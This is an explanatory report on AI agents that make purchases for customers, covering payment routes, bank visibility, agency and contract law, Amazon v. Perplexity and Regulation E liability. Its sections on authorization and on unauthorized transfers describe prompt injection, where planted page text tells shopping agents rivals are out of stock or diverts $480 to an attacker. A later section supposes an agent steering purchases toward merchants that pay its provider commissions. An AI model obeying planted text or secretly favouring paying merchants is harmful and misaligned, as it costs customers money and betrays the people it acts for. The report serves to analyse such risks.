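# Telling authorized AI agents from fraudulent ones in payments and banking

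## How AI agents pay, and what a bank can see

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that chooses and carries out actions for a person without asking them to approve each step. Some agents can now shop for a customer, who sets a goal, such as a cheap flight to Washington within the month. The agent finds and compares offers, picks one and pays with the customer's money. The customer's bank must then approve or block the payment, though the bank knows little about how it came about.

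Banks have handled automatic bill payments for decades, but these follow a rule the customer set in advance, down to the payee and the date. A customer who uses an AI agent also consents in advance, but only in broad terms, and takes no part at the moment of payment, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for American retail banks. The paper gives the example of telling an agent to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a thirteen-year-old, which sets a price limit but leaves nearly everything else to the software.

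Few people pay this way so far. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October 2026 that agent commerce "remains very small" beside the rest of the company's business (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa processed 281 billion transactions in the year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Research Mastercard cited in July put the agents' share of global online purchases at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value. On those figures, the average agent purchase would be worth about half as much as the average online purchase.

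### From instruction to settlement

A card purchase by an AI agent involves at least six parties. The customer buys from a merchant through an agent, which a company called the agent provider supplies or runs. The merchant's bank accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the banks and sets the rules they follow. The issuer, the bank that issued the customer's card, decides whether to approve the payment. Payment processors, digital wallets and data aggregators (companies such as Plaid that connect outside software to bank accounts) often act as intermediaries between these parties.

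Suppose the customer types a request for a laptop costing at most $500. The agent searches for laptops, reads product pages, chooses one to buy, and fills in the checkout form with card details and a delivery address. The merchant sends the card number and the amount to its bank, and the card network routes the request to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is active, that the customer has enough money or credit, and that the payment's fraud score is acceptable. It then approves or declines the payment, normally within seconds. The card industry calls this approval "authorization", but "issuer approval" is clearer because "authorization" also means the customer's permission.

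No money has moved between the banks at this point. The merchant then ships the laptop, and its bank submits the final charge. The network works out what each bank owes. The issuer then pays the merchant's bank, usually a day or more after the purchase, in a step called settlement.

Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, divide the same sequence into three layers: forming the intent, authorizing the payment and settling it. They would confine the AI model to the first layer, because a model can give different answers to the same request, while the other two layers have to follow fixed rules. They offer this as a design principle and do not claim that every existing system follows it. An issuer works in the second and third layers, but the customer gave the agent the $500 limit in the first, in a conversation that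 neither the issuer nor the merchant took part in.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) points out that agent payments can spread authorization, payment, settlement and delivery across different participants and times, whereas an ordinary checkout keeps permission and payment close together. For example, a customer may give an instruction on Monday and the agent may buy on Thursday, after the price has dropped and the customer has forgotten the instruction.

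### Four routes to the money

**The customer's own login.** The customer gives the agent a password, or lets it operate a browser or phone that is already signed in. The agent uses the bank's website or app as the customer would. The bank sees a valid login, a device, an internet address and a pattern of clicks, but not that software is doing the clicking or what the customer asked the agent to do.

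Faulkner (2026) explains in *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that banks can detect older bots because their timing and navigation differ from a person's and they do not come from the customer's device. An agent in the customer's own browser does come from that device, and Faulkner reports that the banks his company works with cannot reliably tell it from the customer. His company, Darwinium, sells fraud detection, so he has an interest in emphasizing the problem. But Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the American bank Truist, describes a similar problem in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. He says he built working agents in about ten minutes and doubts that Truist's systems would have distinguished their activity from his own. In a Darwinium survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 55% reported already seeing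 legitimate agent activity tied to customers' accounts.

A bank can also mistake an authorized agent for a thief. An agent that runs in its provider's data centre logs in from a machine the bank hasn't seen before, as account thieves tend to do.

**A stored card or a payment token.** The customer can give the agent a card number or let it use one that a shop already keeps on file. The issuer then receives the same message as for any online purchase. It ordinarily includes the card details, the amount, and the merchant's name and line of business, but not the goods, so the issuer cannot confirm that the customer's $480 bought a laptop.

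A payment token replaces the card number with a substitute that the network can limit to one agent, merchant or amount. The newest example is OpenAI's wallet for Pro subscribers in the United States, announced on 13 November in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of how it works. The customer adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and chosen card before each purchase and approves it with a fingerprint or face scan. The network then supplies a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the shop handles the real card details.

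A token protects the card number and can help the issuer recognize the wallet behind a payment, though not automatically. OpenAI warns that payment and risk systems need to recognize legitimate purchases by agents. Merchants may learn more than banks do. According to the Atlanta Fed's *Big firms bet on agentic artificial intelligence in payments* (2025), Mastercard's Agent Pay combines tokens with passkeys (login keys that replace a password), while Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol relies on cryptographic signatures. *Banks need to be at the table*, an opinion piece in American Banker, notes that those signatures let the merchant verify the agent. It also describes a product that FIS, a supplier of banking technology, launched in January 2026 to give issuers data about the agent alongside the card details. Without such data, an issuer has to rely on the card message and its own records.

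**A bank can build an interface for outside software.** The customer signs in at the bank once and grants a named program certain powers. The program connects with its own access code and never needs the customer's password. The bank can see which program is calling, for which customer and what it is requesting, and it can log the calls and cap the amounts. Ward models this on corporate treasury systems, where companies already give software limited, logged authority to move money over direct connections. The broker Robinhood offers consumers a similar arrangement, with a separate account for the agent, hard spending limits and a one-tap off switch. Robinhood and the crypto exchange Coinbase both want customers to bring whichever agent they prefer, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*.

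A bank sees more through this route than through the other three, but it still can't see why the agent makes a request. If a customer sets the agent a limit of $2,000 a month and asks it in conversation for a $500 laptop, the bank knows only about the $2,000 limit.

An AI agent with access to the secret key of a **stablecoin wallet** can pay without a card or bank account. A stablecoin is a digital token, usually pegged to the dollar, whose transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The best-known method is x402, which Coinbase launched in 2025. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the steps. The agent requests something from a server, which replies with a price. The agent signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. An intermediary, called the facilitator, verifies the payment and settles it on the blockchain,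 and the server delivers what the agent requested.

The customer's bank may see money leave for a crypto platform when the customer fills the wallet. It can't see payments made from the wallet, because it isn't a party to them. Anyone can read the ledger, but it shows wallet addresses and amounts, not names or what was bought. Payments by this route are also the hardest to reverse. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that x402 payments settle instantly and have no mechanism for reversal, whereas card networks settle with a delay and give customers chargeback rights, which let the issuer reverse a disputed payment.

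The routes also lack a shared way of identifying agents, so an agent that can identify itself on one may be anonymous on another. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a Bank of England staff blog post, notes that some identity standards work only with particular card networks and that blockchain developers have built their own.

### Whose agent it is, and what it may do

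Authentication means checking who or what is making a request, and authorization means permission to make the payment. People confuse the two because authenticating a human customer has usually been good evidence of authorization. If the right person logged in and pressed "pay", that person presumably meant to pay. With an AI agent, authentication isn't enough to show authorization, just as an employee's badge shows that she works for the firm but not that she may spend $1,900 of its money on a laptop.

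Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant and spoke on the same panel as Ward, listed four things a bank needs to confirm: that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that human, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. The first two concern identity and the last two concern authorization, which a bank can't establish by checking identity, however carefully. Authorization also matters legally. Davidovic and Tourpe write that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an authorized instruction from the account holder or a legal agent, meaning a person or organization with legal power to act for the account holder. When an AI agent makes a purchase, there may be no instruction for that particular transaction.

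The proposed remedy relies largely on digital signatures. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a piece of data to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed exactly that data. If someone later changes $480 to $1,900, the check fails. A mandate is a record of what the customer allowed, signed this way so that changes to its terms can be detected. But a valid signature proves only that somebody used the key, and that could be a thief who copied it or an agent that misunderstood its task.

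Attackers can also misdirect an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text where the agent will read it in order to change what it does. This works because the model reads the customer's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and can't reliably distinguish the customer's instructions from text on the page. For example, an attacker might add a line to a product description telling shopping agents that all other sellers are out of stock. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a note by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes such attacks as altering the agent's purchasing instructions. The agent's login, token and keys all remain valid during the attack.

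### One laptop, four cases

A customer tells an AI agent to buy a laptop for at most $500. Four things might follow.

| Case | What happens | Whose software is it? | Did the customer allow it? | What the issuer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent buys a laptop for $480 | The customer's agent | Yes | Valid card details, $480, a shop |
| B | The agent misreads the request and spends $1,900 | The customer's agent | Not at that price | Valid card details, $1,900, a shop |
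| C | A deceptive page leads the agent to pay $480 to a fake shop | The customer's agent | The sum, but not a payment to a fraudster | Valid card details, $480, a shop |
| D | A criminal's software pays with stolen credentials | The criminal's | No | Valid card details, a sum of the criminal's choosing, a shop |

Case B is plausible because AI agents often get purchases wrong even when nobody is attacking them. Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a laptop, and the models failed 42.8% of the test runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its attempts and the worst passed 28.9%. Besides keeping to a budget, a model had to find out the customer's needs in conversation and decline to buy if nothing suited, so the failure rate does not measure how often an agent would overspend.

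Cases A and C can look identical to the issuer, including the exact amount. The difference is that the shop in case C is fraudulent, but a fake shop with a merchant account looks like a real one until customers complain. Case B differs in the amount, but many people pay $1,900 for a laptop, and the issuer doesn't know about the $500 limit. The bank has a better chance of catching case D, because criminals often use stolen credentials on an unfamiliar device. That clue weakens once genuine agents also log in from unfamiliar machines, and it disappears if the criminal has taken over the customer's own computer.

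The customer's complaint afterwards may not help the bank tell these cases apart either. In cases B, C and D, the customer can truthfully say, "I never agreed to that," but a dishonest customer in case A can make the same claim.

Requiring the customer to approve every purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet does, would help in cases B and D. A customer who sees $1,900 on the screen can stop case B before any money moves, and a thief in case D would need to get past the face or fingerprint check. Approval might not stop case C, because the screen would show what the customer asked for, a laptop at $480. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects customers to delegate more to their agents over time, so the check may not stay on every purchase.

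## When an AI agent's act binds the customer

Suppose an AI agent has spent $1,900 on a laptop against a limit of $500, as in case B. Federal payment rules govern the customer's request to get her money back from the bank. For a bank account, much depends on whether she gave the agent an access device, meaning a card, code or other means of starting a transfer. For a credit card, the result depends on whether the agent had authority to use the card. But the shop also has a claim, because it shipped the laptop and expects to be paid. Whether she owes the shop $1,900, and whether she can recover any of it from the agent provider, depends on contract law and on the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts count as another's.

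### The rules for human agents

Judges made most American agency law, state by state. Courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which summarizes the case law but is not binding. It defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, shows that she agrees to have another person, the agent, act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. A company counts as a person for this purpose.

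A legal agent has actual authority to do something if, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. This test can cover acts the principal never mentioned. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, though the post office would have charged $75. The boss said nothing about carriers or cost, so the assistant could reasonably think the more expensive carrier was acceptable and probably had authority to use it. But a human assistant explicitly told to spend at most $500 has no actual authority to spend $1,900.

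The shop can't see those orders, but the doctrine of apparent authority protects it. The principal must honor the deal if the shop reasonably believed the agent had authority and that belief traces back to something the principal did. The agent's own assurances don't count. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes two cases that show how far the doctrine reaches. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), the company had authorized its agent to hire singers only on terms that tied their pay to revenue from the recitals. The agent hired them on the usual unconditional terms, and the company had to pay because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an e-mail address at Recovery Express ordered scrap railcars, and his check for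 $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued the company and lost. The court held that an e-mail address shows some connection with a company, but not the power to buy railcars for it.

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She can do this through words or conduct, provided she knows the material facts. A customer who unpacks the $1,900 laptop and uses it for a month has probably ratified the purchase. She can't ratify only part of the purchase, for example by keeping the laptop but paying only $500.

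Agents owe duties in return. The Restatement requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its actual authority and obey lawful instructions. Desai and Riedl add the duty of care, which requires the competence normal for the agent's kind of work. An agent that breaks these duties may have to compensate the principal, and one that exceeds its authority may be liable for the deal itself.

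### Tool, quasi-agent or service

All these rules assume that the agent is a person. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, which Wu (2026) quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, excludes software: "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." A program can't hold rights or owe obligations, so it can't be a principal or an agent. DeMott compares it to a typewriter or a fax machine. If a program malfunctions, even in ways that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty machine. DeMott rejects comparing a malfunctioning program to an employee who goes off on business of his own, which sometimes lets the employer escape liability.

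On this view an AI agent is a tool and its purchases are the customer's own. The rule has a good practical case, since the customer picked the software, set it running and benefits when it finds a bargain, while the shop cannot inspect her instructions. If customers could keep the good purchases and disown the bad ones, shops would have little reason to sell to AI agents at all. But the rule suits a machine that does what its settings dictate, and it has no test for one that chooses what to buy and departs from an instruction given in ordinary English. Applied strictly, it means the customer must pay the shop even if the agent exceeds the $500 limit.

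A court could instead apply agency law to the AI agent by analogy, without treating it as a person. Agency law already has tests for vague and incomplete instructions, which are the kind people give to AI agents. In May 2026 the Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards, an industry group, took roughly this approach in *CFES Issues Recommendations on Agentic Payments Guardrails*. It drew on agency law to describe how to verify the relationship, define the agent's permission and assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

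Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to equate AI agents with legal agents. They argue that software can't consent to anything, and that the penalties that discipline human agents have no effect on it because it doesn't fear a lawsuit. The analogy also fits poorly with the definition of actual authority, which depends on what the agent reasonably believed. A judge could ask what a sensible human assistant would have understood by the same words, which seems workable but would be a new rule. Even if the judge finds that the software exceeded its authority, it has no money to pay anyone.

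The agent provider can agree to act for a customer, owe her duties and has the money to compensate her, which is one reason to treat the provider as the legal agent and the software as its means of doing the job. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, concludes that the provider is the only plausible candidate for legal agent and would have to take full responsibility for what its software does. Wu likewise argues that only the provider, not the code, can hold or exceed authority.

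It is less clear that the provider has agreed to act as the customer's agent. Agency requires consent and control, and a provider can say that it merely sold access to software. Desai and Riedl expect its terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do. The customer also has only partial control, because she can tell the AI agent what to buy but the provider's instructions to the model override hers. The provider's argument is fairly strong if the customer runs the software on her own computer and picks every setting. It is much weaker if the provider runs the AI agent on its servers, holds the payment token and advertises that it will shop for her.

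An AI agent that helps a customer may be acting for the business she is dealing with. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveler who asks an airline's own AI agent to find a flight under $300. The software acts for the airline, and the traveler is the third party.

### What the electronic-transactions statutes settle

Legislatures dealt with part of this problem long before AI agents could shop. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model state law, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act covers sales of goods but not wire transfers, which have their own rules in the commercial code.

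Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing each one. Despite the name, the official comment calls it a tool and says that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters thought AI programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

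Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. According to the comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. A customer therefore can't escape a purchase merely by showing that she never saw the checkout page.

The shop must still show that the order was the customer's. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comment, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as that person's own. The comment gives the example of a computer that issues a purchase order when stock reaches a set level. That computer does what its owner set it to do, so the example doesn't settle what happens when an AI agent ignores a limit. Even when an order is attributed to the customer,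 its effect depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law.

Section 10, on errors, gives little help to a customer with an AI agent. Its most generous rule lets an individual cancel after making a mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. This protects a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, but it doesn't cover errors by the customer's own software. The comment has an example close to case B, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer changes the order to 1,000. The buyer can cancel if the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, the buyer followed it, and the seller would have found the change by following it but didn't. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies, along with any contract between the parties.

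Under the law of mistake, a buyer whose own side made the error can usually cancel only if the seller had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A shop that sells one laptop at its normal price of $1,900 has no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the buyer's agent ordered forty for delivery to a private house.

Congress passed a matching rule in 2000 in the *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act*, known as E-SIGN. A contract doesn't lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act doesn't explain what makes an action attributable. Under both statutes, an AI agent's checkout can produce a contract, but the law of agency, contract and mistake governs disputes about whether the agent followed its instructions.

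### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important American ruling on shopping agents so far is about whether an agent may enter a shop's website against the shop's wishes, not whether its acts bind the customer. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the customer's account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal anti-hacking law (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) and its California counterpart.

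In March 2026 a district court barred the Assistant from Amazon, holding that the customers' permission wasn't enough without Amazon's (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court found that the Assistant was "a tool, not a person" (Ravia and Hammer, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Shopping Agent*, 2026). The person who accessed Amazon was therefore the customer, with the Assistant's help.

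Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The ruling lifted a temporary order and sent the case back to the district court, so it is not a final judgment.

The decision supports classifying the agent as a tool, but only under a computer-crime statute. A customer may be the person who accessed the store and still dispute what her software bought there. The reasoning also depended on the Assistant's design, in which the customer's own computer communicates with Amazon while the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. Wu points out that the judges left open whether, on different facts, a provider's control over an agent could make the provider the one who accesses the store. That could matter for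 agents that run on a provider's servers. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for, and would presume it was the customer unless the provider had used the session for its own purposes.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ruled on a case involving a seller's agent. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly indicated that a customer could have a discount, which the airline then refused to pay. Desai and Riedl report that the airline argued it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and that the tribunal rejected this argument. The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind other courts. This ruling also didn't decide when a customer must pay for her own software's mistake.

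### Who could sue whom

The classification greatly affects what the customer owes in case B, but not in cases A and D. The table shows the likely results under American common law, ignoring any refund from the bank.

| Case | The AI agent is a tool | The law treats it like a legal agent | The provider is the legal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a $480 laptop, as asked | The customer owes the price | The customer owes the price | The customer owes the price, but can sue the provider if it was disloyal |
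| B: a $1,900 laptop | The customer owes the price unless the law of mistake releases her, and can sue the provider only for breach of contract or faulty software | The customer owes the price if the shop could reasonably rely on her conduct or she ratifies | As in the previous column, but she can sue the provider for disobedience, and the shop can sue it if she escapes payment |
| C: $480 to a fake shop | The customer can cancel for fraud and sue the fraudster, and perhaps the provider for faulty software | The same | The same, and she can sue the provider if a competent agent would have spotted the fraud |
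| D: a criminal's software | The customer owes nothing, because it was not her tool | The customer owes nothing, because it was not her agent | The provider acted for nobody here, but may be liable if it leaked the credentials |

In case B, the shop may have trouble using the agency-law rule of apparent authority, which protects someone who believes that an agent has power to act for another. If an AI agent fills in the checkout form with the customer's name and card, the shop may believe that it is dealing with the customer herself and not know that an agent is involved. Estoppel, another rule in the Restatement, fits better. It makes a person liable to someone who reasonably relied on the belief that a transaction was on her account, if she caused that belief intentionally or carelessly. It is arguable whether giving an AI agent a card with a $5,000 credit limit and an instruction to spend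 $500 is careless.

A shop that does know it is selling to an AI agent can cite *Kidd*. The customer gave the agent the means to buy laptops, and the shop could not see her private limit, just as the singers could not see Edison's unusual terms. If the agent shows the shop the $500 limit along with the order, the shop can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to spend $1,900. So a customer has a legal reason to have her limits sent with the order, whether or not any computer enforces them.

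Her claim against the provider is harder to predict. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by an American law firm, describes such claims as unresolved and predicts that courts will decide them case by case, based on what the customer said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The provider may hold most of those records. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that contracts can modify an agent's duties, and that providers' terms of service often require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap damages. A customer who must bring her claim alone may decide that recovering a $1,400 overspend isn't worth the trouble.

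### Instructions with gaps

Case B is fairly simple because the customer stated a limit and the agent broke it. Goodwin describes a harder dispute, in which an AI agent books a flight that meets every condition the customer gave but allows one hour between planes. In that hour the customer has to clear customs and check her bags in again. She never said that she had to be able to make the connection, because nobody would think to say it.

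If a human travel agent had booked the ticket, the customer would have a good argument that the agent lacked actual authority, since no competent travel agent could reasonably believe that she wanted a flight she was likely to miss. One can apply the same test to software by asking what a competent human would have understood. But the airline would have seen a normal booking for a route it sells, so the customer would probably still owe the fare and have to claim it from the AI agent's provider. If the AI agent is only a tool, she can't rely on the duty of care that a travel agent owes, so she would have to show that the software was defective or that the provider broke its contract.

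Desai and Riedl note that a principal who gives an agent wide discretion may regret it later, but the agent's reasonable choices still bind her. A customer who asks for the cheapest flight and gets one with a five-hour overnight wait in an airport has a ticket she can use, and probably no claim.

A provider could avoid many of these disputes by making the customer review the terms of each purchase. Goodwin considers this the more effective protection but warns that it would make the product less attractive, since people use AI agents partly to avoid such reviews.

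### Commissions from merchants

An AI agent can also obey every instruction and still serve someone else's interests. Suppose in case A the same laptop was on sale elsewhere for $450, and the agent bought it for $480 because the shop pays the provider a commission. The purchase is within the $500 limit, so the customer owes the shop the $480. If the provider is her legal agent, though, it may have broken the Restatement's rule against taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with a transaction made for the principal. She could then sue the provider for her loss and perhaps for the commission.

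A human agent who takes such payments can usually be caught and punished. An AI agent's preference may be hidden in the ranking of search results or in an instruction the customer never sees. Desai and Riedl observe that computer science has no counterpart to the duty of loyalty, and they want developers to make loyalty part of training. That might make agents more loyal, but it wouldn't by itself give a customer anyone to sue.

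The provider's best defense is consent. The Restatement allows a principal to consent in advance to a particular type of transaction, but the agent must deal fairly and disclose the facts that would affect her judgment. A statement in the terms of service that the provider "may receive compensation from merchants" might not be enough, because it doesn't disclose whether the payments affect which laptop the agent picks. If the provider persuades the court that it is merely selling software, it would not need this consent, because it would owe the customer no duty of loyalty under agency law. She would then have to base her claim on the contract or on consumer-protection law.

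## United States: liability for transfers from bank accounts

Suppose the customer in case B had given the AI agent her debit card, and she asks her bank to return the $1,900 that left her checking account. Her rights come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it. Together they require the bank to absorb most of the loss from an "unauthorized" transfer. If the transfer does not meet the legal definition of "unauthorized", she bears the whole loss unless she can recover it from the shop or the agent provider.

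The rules protect only individuals, and only for accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. They cover debit card purchases, payment apps and transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that handles direct deposits and many bill payments. Credit cards have their own statute. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain how Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency, so a payment from a stablecoin wallet may have none of these protections.

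### What makes a transfer unauthorized

Under section 1005.2(m), an electronic transfer from a consumer's account is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes some transfers that meet all three conditions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes the definition with official comments in *§ 1005.2 Definitions*.

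A transfer counts as unauthorized only if someone other than the customer initiated it, which excludes many scams. If a swindler tricks a customer into opening her banking app and sending him $480, she has initiated the transfer herself, so it isn't unauthorized. When an AI agent sends the money, it is much less clear who initiated the transfer.

The condition about authority favors the customer in case B, because her $500 limit ruled out actual authority for the purchase and this part of the definition doesn't depend on what the shop or the bank reasonably believed. A customer could therefore owe the shop under the doctrine of apparent authority and still meet this condition in a claim against her bank.

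Under the regulation, a consumer loses her protection if she benefits from the transfer. The Consumer Bankers Association reverses this condition, listing a benefit among the circumstances that preserve her protection. If she keeps the $1,900 laptop, she has received a benefit, even if she would never have paid that much for it. If she sends it back, or it never arrives, she can say that she received none. In the blog post *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a lawyer who writes for banks, expects this condition to be an obstacle for customers who dispute an AI agent's purchases. His example is an AI ordering system that ran up a $222 order of chicken nuggets at McDonald's, where a customer who ate the nuggets would have a weak claim.

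### Giving someone else the card

The most important exclusion for AI agents is that a transfer isn't unauthorized if the consumer gave the access device to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. A debit card number or a banking password would normally count as an access device.

The official comment applies this rule to people who exceed their authority, such as a family member or co-worker. Suppose a customer lends her nephew her debit card and PIN to withdraw $100, and he withdraws $800. He had no actual authority to take the other $700, but she is liable for the full $800. The usual $50 limit on her losses doesn't apply, because it covers only unauthorized transfers and the exclusion means this wasn't one. The rule is harsh, but she chose to trust him, and the bank couldn't have known about her $100 limit.

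The customer can stop further losses by notifying the bank. If she calls on Tuesday to say that her nephew may no longer use the card, she is still liable for his withdrawal on Monday, but any withdrawal he makes on Wednesday would be unauthorized. The exclusion doesn't depend on whether the bank can recognize his transactions, which matters for AI agents because a bank may be unable to tell an agent from the customer. After she revokes the agent's access, the bank carries the risk of the agent's later transfers, so it has reason to replace the card or password at once.

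The outcome is less clear if the customer tells the bank that her agent may spend no more than $500. The exclusion ends when she notifies the bank that transfers by a person are "no longer authorized", which most naturally describes ending that person's access altogether. She could argue that she has ended the agent's access for larger transfers. The bank could reply that the regulation lets her revoke access but doesn't oblige the bank to enforce a spending limit she set for her agent. This question will matter more if agents start sending the customer's limits with their payments.

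### Stolen access and deceived agents

The exclusion doesn't cover a customer who reads her login code to a caller pretending to be from her bank, even though she gave him the code and a literal reading would include her. The official comment treats a transfer as unauthorized if the person who made it got the access device through fraud or robbery. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, describes CFPB guidance that affirmed this position. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer who is tricked into providing her account information hasn't furnished an access device. A bank also can't increase her share of the loss because she was careless, for example by writing her PIN on the card.

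The FAQs also cover hackers who steal information that a consumer willingly shared with an honest company. So if a criminal breaks into an agent provider's servers, copies a consumer's card number and spends her money, the transfer should be unauthorized, even though she gave the provider the number herself. This is one form of case D. The transfer should also be unauthorized if the "shopping assistant" she downloaded was a fake built to collect card numbers.

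Case C is harder because a fake shop deceives the customer's genuine agent into paying $480. If the shop keeps the card number and charges another $900 a week later, that charge is unauthorized because neither the customer nor her agent agreed to it. It is debatable whether the original $480 payment was also unauthorized. The customer can argue that the shop got her card details by fraud and used them to take her money. The bank can reply that her agent ordered a laptop for $480 and the shop charged exactly that amount, so the fraud concerned the goods and not access to the account.

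Prompt injection raises the same problem. Suppose hidden text on a web page causes the agent to send $480 to the attacker through a payment app. The attacker never obtains the customer's password, so the comment on fraud doesn't clearly cover the transfer. The customer's best argument is another example in the FAQs, in which a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses its mobile wallet to send himself money. The CFPB treats that transfer as unauthorized even though the consumer never gave the fraudster anything. The bank would answer that the attacker deceived the agent without taking control of it, and that a customer who is deceived into sending money herself has no protection.

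The comparison with the hacked phone seems strongest if the hidden text replaces the customer's instructions, for example by making the agent send money to a payee unrelated to her request. It is weaker if the page only contains false claims about a laptop, like those a dishonest shop might make to a human buyer. None of the CFPB's examples involves software that reads an attacker's words and acts on them, so a court would have to choose between these analogies.

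### Who is the "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organization, and software is neither. A customer in case B might therefore argue that the exclusion can't apply to her, because it covers only a "person" who was furnished with the access device, and she gave her card to a program.

This argument fails because the definition of an unauthorized transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the AI agent isn't a person, then either the consumer made the transfer using her software or no person made it, and she isn't protected in either case.

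The agent provider fits the text better, since a company is an organization. A customer who enters her card number in the provider's app has probably furnished the card to the provider, just as the aunt furnished hers to her nephew. If the provider's software then spends $1,900, the customer is fully liable under the comment on exceeding authority. So in case B she bears the loss whether the law treats the software as her tool or the provider as the person to whom she gave the card.

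An account holder is better off if a court finds that the provider initiated the transfer but that she never furnished the provider with an access device. Suppose the AI agent works in a browser on her computer, where she is already logged in to her bank. The provider's servers choose what to click but never receive her password, so a court could find that the provider made the payment without being furnished an access device. But a court seems more likely to find that she furnished access by letting the provider control a logged-in browser, or that she made the payment herself, using the agent as a tool.

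### Whether a limited token counts

Payment tokens give the customer a stronger argument that she didn't furnish an access device. An access device must be something that "may be used by the consumer" to initiate transfers. If a token works only for one AI agent, the customer can argue that it isn't her access device because she can't use it. She can also argue that it was the card network that supplied the token to the provider.

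The bank would answer that she uses the token through the agent, that she supplied the underlying card when she set up the wallet, and that the token exists only because she asked for it. It would add that the exclusion is meant to make customers responsible for the people they trust with their money, whatever form the access takes.

Both readings are plausible, because the customer's is closer to the rule's wording and the bank's is closer to its apparent purpose. But that purpose is a weaker argument for the bank when the limit is set in a token, because the companies that issue and process the token can enforce the limit, whereas no bank could have enforced what the aunt said to her nephew. If a token is capped at $500, the $1,900 purchase should fail. The legal question matters more if the token allows $2,000 a month and the customer mentioned the $500 limit only in conversation with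 the agent.

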